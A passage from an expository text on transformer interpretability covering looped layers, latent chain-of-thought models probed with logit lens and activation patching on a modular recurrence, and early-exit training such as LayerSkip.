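Balef and colleagues then trained three small models: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one that ran a single layer up to six times. The looped model performed almost as well as the six-layer one, and the single-layer model did clearly worse. They conclude that depth in these models mainly allows repeated computation. One repeated layer is enough for the task at this scale, but the six separate layers may still have learned different functions, and the damage from swapping layers suggests that those in the larger models did. In Jastrzębski and colleagues' image classifiers, shared blocks also achieved only part of what separate blocks did.

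### Steps that the network leaves out

Some models are meant to reason in steps without writing them down. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a three-layer transformer trained to do this with a method called CODI. In training, the model sometimes writes out every step of a solution and sometimes produces six unlabelled vectors instead. The training pushes the model's internal state just before the answer to be the same in both cases.

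The task is a calculation that has to go in order. Starting from s₁ = x₁, each step computes

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50),

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 7, the values are 3, 13 and 42. The 13 is a sub-result and not a guess at 42.

With two steps, the logit lens showed the sub-result at all six vectors, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Liang and Pan then changed the second input and restored the original residual stream at single positions. Restoring it just before the six vectors brought back the right answer every time. When they changed the third input instead, restoring the stream had no effect at the six vectors but did at the answer position. The model therefore builds the sub-result in the vectors, sends the third input straight to the answer position, and combines the two there, which matches the staged-computation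 reading.

With four or more steps, only the last one or two sub-results were readable. When Liang and Pan replaced the modulus 50 with a prime such as 41, none were readable in the longer calculations, and accuracy dropped sharply. They attribute the difference to how much information each step loses. Modulo 50, multiplying 3 or 8 by 10 gives the same result, so later steps don't depend on which number came before. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information in this way. The answer then depends mostly on the last few inputs, and the model can skip the early steps. Modulo a prime, no step loses information, so the model would need the whole chain. The hidden vectors therefore needn't follow the algorithm, even when it is known and the model was trained on every written step.

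### Training the early layers to answer

A final group of models learns to give usable answers before the last layer, mainly to save time. LayerSkip, which Elhoushi and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the unembedding to middle layers during training and adds up the losses:

total loss = Σ c(l) · (loss of the readout at layer l),

where c(l) sets how much each layer counts. When the model generates text, its early layers draft several tokens, and the remaining layers check the draft and replace what they would not have chosen. *LoopFill* (2026) applies a related idea to looped models. It starts work on the following tokens using an answer from an early pass, and a deeper pass can propose a different token if the model's confidence in the first one falls.

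The summed loss penalizes a middle layer for holding a wrong answer that the unembedding can read. In the three-token network, the readout before the last layer ranks A first and has a loss of 2.14 on the right token, B. Ordinary training doesn't include that loss, so the network can leave a later layer to convert A into B. LayerSkip adds it to the training objective, and the network does better if it reaches B sooner or stores the A in a direction that doesn't affect the unembedding's output. Good early answers in such a model are therefore a product of its training objective, and are little evidence about models whose training scores only the last layer.

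Even this objective doesn't guarantee claim 5, because the later layers could still work out their own answer without using the early one.
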